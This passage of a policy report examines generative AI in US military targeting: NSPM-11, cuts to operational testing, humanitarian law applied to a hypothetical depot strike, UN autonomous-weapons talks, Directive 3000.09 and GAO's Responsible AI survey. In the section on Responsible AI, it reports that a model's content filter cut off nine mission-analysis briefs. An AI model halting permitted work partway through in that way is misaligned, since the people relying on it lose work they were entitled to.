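Releases have been slower than the target. When GenAI.mil opened, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow Gemini, but they took almost nine months to arrive, according to Vincent. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT first went through "months of security testing". Kane and Chaudhry point out that a security review establishes whether software endangers the network, not whether it does what the seller claims. They would speed up that review with provisional approvals and keep a separate, independent test of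 the model's abilities that nobody could relax.

### NSPM-11

President Trump set AI policy for all the national security agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists assurance as one of four pillars, with adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must test their AI rigorously and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "without failure, under given conditions", which a trial count measures. Robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions, where the 3/n rule helps least because testers have no obvious set of cases to sample from.

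One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. If officials enforce this, a supplier couldn't secretly replace a model between the test and the mission, but the government could still approve an update without repeating any tests.

Kane and Chaudhry (Chaudhry works on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute) agree that many of the old barriers had to go. But they object that the memorandum names assurance as a priority without assigning an office or money to it. They are right that it provides no money, and even its planned AI test range depends on Congress appropriating funds.

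Kane and Chaudhry are only partly right about responsibility. The memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, or until 3 October, to develop an assurance strategy and submit standard test methods. But applying a method to every new model is much more work than writing it, and the memorandum doesn't assign that work to an office. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deadline to NSPM-11, but it comes from the January strategy. The memorandum calls only for the most advanced models "without delay".

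Kane and Chaudhry considered two offices that could take on the testing and concluded that neither had the capacity. The department's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The operational test office had lost most of its posts. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadlines for all three.

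### Fewer independent testers

Some criticism of military testing is not about AI. In its December 2025 report, GAO compared the department's policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a product), and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for major programmes and the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, mostly did not, and these two routes account for most weapons spending.

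GAO proposed bringing testers in sooner, so that they find problems while these are still cheap to fix. This would suit language models well, since testers who know that an update is coming can prepare test cases in advance. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which would have added continuing user feedback to test plans, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. In a letter of 12 August 2026, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Democratic lawmakers told Hegseth that the department had not yet addressed any of the 13.

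The same letter objects to cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. Hegseth described some of the office's functions as redundant and expected to save $300 million a year.

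The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing. The number of programmes per post still rose from about two to almost four, although the posts include administrative staff and leave out military personnel.

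Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the reorganisation abolished the directorate responsible for emerging technologies. The office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Its staff told GAO that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify any case of this.

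Outsiders will find it harder to discover one because the office had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter and Terrill (2026), *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

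## What do international law and international declarations require?

No treaty specifically covers generative models in war. International humanitarian law (the law that limits how wars are fought, also called the law of armed conflict) still governs any strike they help to plan, because its rules apply to the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever tools they use. Governments have also signed declarations on military AI, which go into more detail about testing and training but have no legal force. UN talks on autonomous weapons could one day produce a treaty, but it would probably not cover a model that only gives advice.

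### A strike recommended from week-old imagery

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has neither signed nor ratified it. The core of the three rules below still binds these countries as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as law.

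Suppose a multimodal model examines satellite photographs of the depot from the earlier example and recommends bombing all four warehouses. The newest photograph is a week old and shows soldiers unloading crates at three of the warehouses.

Distinction forbids aiming attacks at civilians or civilian objects. A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The age of the photograph therefore matters. If, for illustration, there is a 10% chance each day that the enemy moves the shells elsewhere, the chance that they are still there after a week is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The law sets no minimum probability, but the protocol says that in case of doubt, attackers must presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. Each warehouse also needs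 its own justification, so crates at three of them don't make the fourth a lawful target.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Information about both can go out of date. From the week-old photograph, a commander might expect 4,000 shells and two night watchmen, when there are now 1,000 shells and 30 displaced people sleeping in the charity's building. A model can estimate either number, but no formula can weigh shells against lives, so the commander has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. The law assesses that judgment on the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who took care may therefore have complied with the law despite a mistake that killed many people, but may have broken it by bombing carelessly even if nobody was harmed.

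Precautions are duties that apply before and during an attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the strike if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit. If a drone could photograph the depot in 40 minutes, and the enemy's guns will need its shells for days, checking the target again is clearly feasible. If every drone is grounded but someone intercepted a message about the shells yesterday, a strike could be lawful despite the old photograph. Approving the strike without noticing the photograph's date would be very hard to defend.

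Staffs often skip checks because they are short of time. Human Rights Watch accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but argues that an army can't choose a fast AI-enabled way of fighting and then use lack of time as an excuse. This argument is persuasive when the attacker controls the timing, as on the first day of a planned air campaign, but weaker when the enemy does, as when a missile launcher is about to fire.

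### Does advisory software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article binds only parties to the protocol, which include China, Russia, Britain and most other NATO members. The United States is not a party, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires all states to conduct these reviews. The protocol doesn't prescribe a procedure or create an outside body to check the results, and states rarely publish them.

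The protocol also leaves "means" and "method" undefined, so states can disagree about whether software that only gives advice needs a review. On the narrow view, means of warfare are weapons and the systems and platforms that deliver them. Software that summarizes intelligence reports would not qualify, because a summary does not injure anyone. If informing a commander were enough to require a review, maps, radios and spreadsheets would need one too, and there would be more reviews than lawyers could complete.

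On the broader view, a method of warfare is a way of fighting. Software that lets a headquarters nominate 1,000 targets a day would count, because it changes how an army fights at least as much as a new bomb does. Human Rights Watch leans towards this view. Its June 2026 briefing on AI that supports decisions, rather than on autonomous weapons, treats the review duty as one way to find out how such systems behave.

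The broader view fits the purpose of Article 36 better, at least for software that ranks targets or estimates civilian harm. Reviewers could address the reasonable worry about maps and spreadsheets by looking at the use instead of the product. A language model would then need a review before it summarised target files, but not before it filled in travel forms. An update would raise the question again, because tests of the old version may not apply to the new one, and neither may a legal review that relies on them.

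The dispute matters because a review takes place before the software reaches a headquarters, when lawyers can still demand more tests or refuse approval. The duty to take precautions applies whether or not anyone has reviewed the software, but Human Rights Watch points out that this duty assumes an attacker can foresee how a tool will perform. An officer with half an hour per target can't test a language model to find out.

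### Who is responsible when the recommendation was wrong?

Suppose the commander accepts the recommendation and the bombs kill people in the fourth warehouse.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible in law. Under Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual, and the state cannot defend itself by blaming the software. But a violation must still have occurred, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake is one. Few courts could hear the case, and a government may offer victims' families money without admitting that it broke the law.

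A criminal case against the commander would be much harder. Under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would generally have to prove that the commander meant to attack civilians or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who believed a summary with no warnings or caveats would have had neither that intent nor that knowledge. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which many lawyers interpret as including recklessness. On that reading, a commander who had seen the model omit important reports before and still used it without checking its output would be at greater risk of criminal liability than one who had not seen such omissions.

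Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. But those subordinates must be people, because a language model can't commit a crime.

The operator who passed on the summary would have a similar defence, and usually knows less about the strike than the commander. A court martial for neglect of duty is more realistic than a war crimes trial, because military law can punish carelessness.

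The developer is the most remote party. An engineer who knowingly helped an army commit a crime could be an accomplice, but supplying a general-purpose model that sometimes leaves out information is very different. Victims could try to sue the company, but US courts have given military contractors broad protection when they build to government specifications, and often dismiss claims that arise from combat.

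A bad recommendation can therefore lead to deaths without anyone being criminally guilty. This can also happen without AI. After the 2015 airstrike on the hospital in Kunduz, which involved no language model, the US military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. Using a model does make a case harder to reconstruct, since a human analyst can at least testify about why they left out a report. Human Rights Watch adds that companies' licensing and contracts for these systems create new obstacles to accountability.

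States in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have reached a consensus that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Under this principle, people can't escape accountability by blaming a machine, but it doesn't settle which person is accountable.

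### Declarations on military AI

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known binding law written specifically for AI, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to civilian customers must still follow the act for those sales. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

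The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and released the final text that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. It defines military AI to include decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it covers models that only give advice. Endorsing states "should" take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI within the law, whether or not a system counts as a means or method of warfare. They should also test each system for "explicit, well-defined uses" and train the people who use or approve it, partly to reduce automation bias.

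A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same month. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action there. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed blueprint calling for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI, including human judgment and control over the use of force. About 60 states supported it, but China did not. Both texts cover military AI in general, so they also apply to advisory models.

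Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to Heise's *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War* (2026), only 35 of the 80 states signed the summit's recommendations, which call on governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the recommendations were not binding.

NATO defence ministers adopted six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to all AI applications, and the alliance's revised strategy of July 2024 mentions generative AI by name. The reliability principle calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing within them. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit that description well, because officers can ask it about anything.

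Human Rights Watch objects that the language of "responsibility" in these texts is vague and risks obscuring states' existing obligations. The criticism is fair for much of the wording, but less so for the passages on automation bias and testing, which address software more specifically than Additional Protocol I does. The larger weakness is that a state can endorse a declaration and then ignore it without breaking any law.

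### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has dealt with autonomous weapons and other military AI in separate resolutions. In the first committee vote on autonomous weapons, in 2023, the result was 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The Assembly voted on three texts in December 2025:

| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Does it cover models that only advise? |
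|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Not as such |
| Military AI more broadly | 167 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Yes, within those systems |

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so they don't oblige anyone to change a targeting process, even when 167 states vote in favor. The main practical result of the resolution on military AI was three days of informal discussions in 2026.

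The United States and Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States had supported the previous year's text on autonomous weapons, and Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration partly explains the reversal. China abstained on autonomous weapons but neither opposed nor abstained on military AI. In October 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

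The nuclear text demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over command systems that include AI, according to the United Nations. Britain, France, the United States and Russia voted against it. The first three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so a vote against the text doesn't mean a country wants software to make them.

The informal discussions, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN gathering on military AI in general. The United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed Maven and tools that recommend courses of action. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed anything binding. Participants reached no consensus on what to do, though most thought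 more talks would be useful.

The UN discussion of military AI is the one most relevant to generative models, and it is years behind the one on autonomous weapons. When the secretary-general asked for views on military AI, 31 states replied, compared with 73 for an earlier, similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have better developed positions on autonomous weapons.

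### The autonomous weapons talks

Since 2017, a group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Much of the argument has been over definitions. The group's draft text covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three abilities, partly to keep guided missiles outside the rules. New Zealand, Britain and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that including "identify" could make the rules too narrow.

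Either version of the definition excludes a system if a person must approve each target. The depot system would therefore fall outside the treaty, even though the officer approving its targets has only a one-line summary and ten seconds to press a button. Such a treaty could even encourage armies to keep a token approver. But the definition could cover an advisory model's output when that output feeds directly into an autonomous weapon, as when a planner interprets "vehicles" for armed drones that then attack on their own.

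States also disagree about whether existing law requires human control. By 2025 most of them supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the law already requires such control, at least implicitly. The United States argued that it is useful guidance for complying with the law but not a legal requirement. If the law does require it, an attack without that control could be unlawful even if it breaks no other rule, such as proportionality.

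In September 2026 the experts finished their mandate with a text that 128 countries accepted, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's review conference, which meets every five years, then had to decide in November whether to start negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed over the week:

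- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft called for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer promised that it would be binding.
- By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

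On 21 November the UN arms conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will draft the instrument before deciding whether it should be binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The description has some merit, because the previous mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks the resulting process lets Russia or the United States veto binding rules whenever they like. The convention's consensus rule had always allowed such vetoes, and the new mandate gives treaty supporters nothing to offset them.

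The main positions at the end of 2026 were as follows:

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms, and has its own policy, Directive 3000.09 |
| Russia | Says existing law is enough, and refused the word "negotiate" |
| China | Wants the rules limited to "lethal" systems, and has proposed a narrow ban |
| Treaty supporters | Want a binding protocol, with Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states in the lead |
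| ICRC | Wants binding rules, including a ban on unpredictable weapons and those that target people |

China's 2022 proposal would ban a weapon that is lethal, has no human control at any stage, can't be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately and learns to do more than its makers expected. If the ban covered only weapons with all five features, any weapon that could be stopped after launch would be exempt.

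Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. These states could negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly or outside the UN, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No state could then veto the text, but the United States and Russia, which joined neither of those treaties, would probably stay out of this one too.

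The ICRC said after the conference that it regretted the failure to agree a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that people must stay in control of how wars are fought, whatever weapons, technology or methods armies use. That principle is broad enough to include advisory software, but the two bans the ICRC wants apply only to weapons.

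### A moratorium, or the law as it stands?

Human Rights Watch proposes a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. It is aimed directly at advisory systems and would last until states meet certain conditions. The systems must not rely on data that is unreliable or was gathered in violation of human rights. They must work at a speed and scale that their users can follow, and be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. States must also ensure that software does not in practice make life-and-death decisions that a person merely signs off.

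The legal argument is that the rules on attacks require human judgments about a particular situation, such as whether harm would be excessive. An officer who sees only a model's summary and cannot test it is applying the law to a description that may be wrong. In the depot case, the summary describes four ammunition stores when only three exist, so even a perfect legal analysis of it would be based on a factual error.

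The moratorium could last a long time for language models. Nobody can yet reliably explain why an LLM left out one report and kept another, so a strict reading of "explainable" would exclude every current model. Software can already meet a looser reading that only requires it to list its sources and show which ones it skipped.

The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States argue existing law is sufficient for these weapons. The argument is stronger for advisory models, because a person still decides and the law already applies to that person. Rules that don't mention any technology also don't go out of date when the technology changes. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies when a strike relies on week-old imagery, whether the recommendation came from a model, a junior analyst or a spreadsheet.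 A ban could also remove tools that make checking easier, such as a model that spots a new playground wall in a satellite photograph.

The existing rules seem to cover the depot strike, so the case for new law depends on whether armies can apply such general rules at this pace, and whether anyone can tell afterwards if they did. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether an army did "everything feasible", and it would be much easier to check compliance with a rule that anyone approving a strike on imagery more than 48 hours old must record why no newer imagery was available. States could adopt that rule without a treaty or a moratorium, and Human Rights Watch itself asks them to clarify how existing law applies as well as to consider new law.

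A moratorium would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from a target list whether a language model or a person ranked it. Armies themselves may not always know whether AI was used. The US Department of Defense, for example, could not say whether AI had played a part in its 2024 strikes in Iraq.

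## What do national military rules say, and are they followed?

Armed forces also write rules for themselves. These can be far more specific than a treaty because a defence ministry can order its own staff to run tests and keep records, but the ministry can also rewrite or waive the rules. The most detailed public rules, those of the United States, set demanding conditions for weapons that choose their own targets but only broad principles for a language model that recommends targets to a person. There is little public evidence on whether armed forces follow their rules, and much of it comes from one survey of ten projects.

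### Five principles and a ranked list

In February 2020, nearly three years before the release of ChatGPT, the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, repeats the official wording. The directive doesn't mention language models, but each principle has consequences for a model that ranks the depot from the earlier example against sixty other sites.

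To be responsible, staff must "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for how they use AI. An officer, not the model or its maker, therefore has to answer for the order of the list. That officer should be able to explain why the depot is third without simply citing the model's ranking.

The equitable principle requires "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". A model might rank the depot above a similar site because forty reports mention the depot and two mention the other site, even if that difference only reflects where the drones flew. Testers could remove some of the reports, or swap the names of two towns, and see whether the ranking changes.

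Traceability is probably the hardest requirement for a language model to meet. The people involved need an "appropriate understanding of the technology" and must be able to audit its methods and data sources. A headquarters can log the model's version, the prompt and every document the model was given, but it can't audit a commercial model's training data unless the company shares it. Nobody can yet reliably trace why a model ranked one site above another.

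For reliability, the AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. That includes testing it again when the supplier updates the model. "Rank ammunition depots by how much their loss would reduce shelling this week" is a well-defined use, but "help with targeting" is too vague.

The last principle, governable, requires that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. A language model is easy to switch off, but its ranked list is harder to withdraw because other staff may already have copied it into briefings, flight plans and the target database. The headquarters would need a record of where the list went.

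None of the principles sets a threshold for compliance. Directive 3000.09 orders officials to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements", which implies that they weren't testable as written.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version, which replaced it, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition, which FAS quoted at the time, ended with "human operator". Dropping "human" changes little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

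A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group means particular objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of tank.

Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the road, the hours and the kind of vehicle, then let the weapon find its own targets. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility makes sense, since a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to decide, while the planners of an air campaign have days. But without worked examples, it is hard to show that a particular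 design fails the standard.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

At the first review, the officials check that:

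- the design allows for human judgment
- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions
- the design and the plan for using it take account of risks to anyone who isn't a target
- test plans and a preliminary legal review exist

By the second review, the programme must show results instead of plans. For example, engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If the algorithms or intended targets change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

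Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and they don't target people. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the directive in 2023 and co-wrote the automation-bias experiment described earlier, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change".

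It is hard to tell how well the review works. According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had been required to go through it by 2019, seven years after the first version of the rules. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed approval, or programmes had designed theirs to stay within the exemptions. The department publishes no list of later approvals.

### The revision due in September 2026

According to the text published by the White House, NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

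It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. If it has issued a new version, the definitions and reviews described above may have changed.

DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were hurrying to meet the short deadline when Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to object to it. Gallego (2026) argued that a weapon fielded too quickly could kill American or allied troops, or civilians in a host country, and that the host might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. An adversary who understood this could deceive the weapon to cause such an accident.

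In the first question, Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The 2023 version contains very little about these systems.

### A drone that picks a truck and a model that lists a depot

The loitering munition from the depot case is an autonomous weapon under the directive because it searches for any ammunition truck on the depot road. "Any ammunition truck" is a type of target rather than a specific group, so nobody has selected the truck that the munition hits. The munition isn't defending a base or a ship, so the three officials had to approve it twice before the commander could use it, unless the deputy secretary granted a waiver.

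In a second case, a language model reads the intelligence files and ranks sixty sites, with the depot third. An officer approves the top ten, and a missile flies to each set of coordinates. The missile isn't autonomous, because a person chose its target. The language model falls outside the directive, which excludes systems that "are not weapon systems".

The directive wouldn't require the senior review even if the model, the officer's screen and the missile together formed one weapon system, as a lawyer could argue. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and the directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the things they may do, provided an operator keeps control of the selection.

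Only the first system needs approval from three of the department's most senior officials, although it might destroy a few trucks in an afternoon while the second could influence hundreds of strikes in a week. The rest of the law and the five principles still apply to the missile strikes, but the directive does not set a minimum time for the officer to check the list or require the officer to open any of the reports.

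The distinction made more sense in 2012, when targeting software mostly sorted data that people had gathered, and staff had time to recheck its recommendations. It now depends on whether the officer who approves a target is making a real decision.

### Should the definition change?

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules on autonomous weapons should also cover the software that commands drones and munitions. The existing definition is based on what a system does, not what it is made of, but people still apply it mainly to the drones and munitions themselves. CSIS says command software can already combine sensor feeds, assign targets and decide when to strike, and will soon do so without an operator. A single small-drone strike in Ukraine can occupy three to six people, so armies with thousands of drones have a strong incentive to hand that work to software. If the rules cover only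 the munition, the software that makes these decisions will not have to pass the tests they require.

CSIS would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can choose and attack targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software commanding it. This definition would cover a planner that dispatches armed drones by itself, but not the ranked list in the depot case, because an officer still approves each target. CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and this much broader wording would include the list. A system could still avoid review under the narrow wording by having a token approver, while the broad wording might require review of almost any military software.

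The broad version would be hard to carry out. Suppose that 50 of the department's 378 reported AI use cases help to choose targets, and that each is substantially updated every two months. Senior officials who also run large parts of the department would then have 300 updates to review each year, more than one every working day. They would probably start approving them without reading much, which is the same problem the review was meant to prevent lower in the organisation.

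Opponents of a full rewrite also worry that a 90-day revision, under a memorandum that calls for removing "unnecessary barriers", could weaken the tests for drones while fixing the definition for software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, accepts that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but wants the department to update its definitions rather than overhaul them.

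A separate rule for software that recommends targets would avoid much of this trouble. For each use, it could require test results, evidence that reviewers catch planted errors, and approval from a named official below the top level. The definition of an autonomous weapon could then stay narrow. CSIS would probably find this too cautious, since it also wants the military to experiment with autonomy now and warns that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. But exercises are a good place to gather the evidence the rule would need.

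### What "Responsible AI" means since January 2026

Responsible AI is the department's name for its approach to putting the five principles into practice. A memorandum of May 2021 added six "tenets" to guide the work, and a 2022 plan divided it into 64 tasks. The department wanted from the start to adopt AI quickly, and the 2022 plan argued that people adopt it faster when they have good reason to trust it.

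According to GAO, Hegseth's January 2026 strategy clarified that Responsible AI is to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The strategy also made the "objectivity" of models a primary criterion for buying them. Liang reports that Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

Under the older meaning of "responsible", an official assessing a target-ranking model would ask about tests, bias and records. Now the official also has to read the supplier's terms. This check is separate from testing, so even a well-tested model could fail because its maker forbids its use in autonomous weapons.

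A reasonable argument for the change is that elected governments and the law should set the limits on armed force, not a company's terms of service. A model that refuses halfway through a task is also a practical problem. In the mission-analysis test, for example, Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its briefs.

However, "lawful" is a much lower standard than the five principles. No law forbids a headquarters from owning a model that omits a decisive report from 4% of its summaries, but the reliability principle should rule out using that model for target files. The department could drop usage limits from its contracts and still demand the tests. GAO's October description still uses the older meaning of Responsible AI, as the way the department implements the five principles. The strategy also requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to align existing AI guidance with it, which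 could change the older documents too.

### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO, the congressional auditor, published its review of Responsible AI on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten parts of the department, including all five of its armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. An official from each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, so only some involved generative models.

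| Question | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Had the team identified risks in operational use? | Six had, four had not |
| Did the requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said they did not |
| Would anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |

A team has to look for risks before it can find any, so the first row is less alarming than it sounds. The four teams that identified none may be the greater concern, unless their projects were simple or at an early stage. The second row is more worrying. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials in these four cases said no requirement matched the tenets. A team can still test its software well without such requirements, but a contractor usually builds what the requirements ask for.

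Uncertainty about monitoring matters most for a model that its supplier keeps updating.

The results were better for governance, where all ten components had taken at least one step to apply the tenet to their project. Nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. But it is easier to write a committee into guidance than to give it staff and authority, and the survey doesn't measure what these bodies have achieved.

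Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarises GAO's findings, reports two further comments from the services that bear directly on targeting. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where most target files are kept. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, which could leave an officer there unable to meet the traceability principle despite trying hard.

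GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, where the components share solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO they had difficulties during that period that working together might have eased. The council has met since, but it has no charter setting out who does what or how often it should meet.

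The Responsible AI Division was short of staff too. Oliverio reported that it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The ten had included a post for an AI ethicist. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while a reorganisation continued. Its parent office had already lost some standing in August 2025, when the department made it report to the under secretary for research instead of directly to the deputy defence secretary. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan remained unfinished.

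GAO recommended that the department create a charter for the council and act on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that, according to GAO, the department had done neither by 22 October, and that the department did not answer when NPR asked for a date. The department had had only eight days to act, although the auditors had been at work since September 2024. An older GAO recommendation, that the department finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, is also still open.

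GAO did not choose the ten projects at random and warns that the results don't describe the department as a whole. Even if the sample had been random, finding that four of ten projects lacked matching requirements would mean the true share across hundreds of projects could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The officials were also reporting on their own work. They answered between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth's new strategy, so the survey can't show what that strategy changed.

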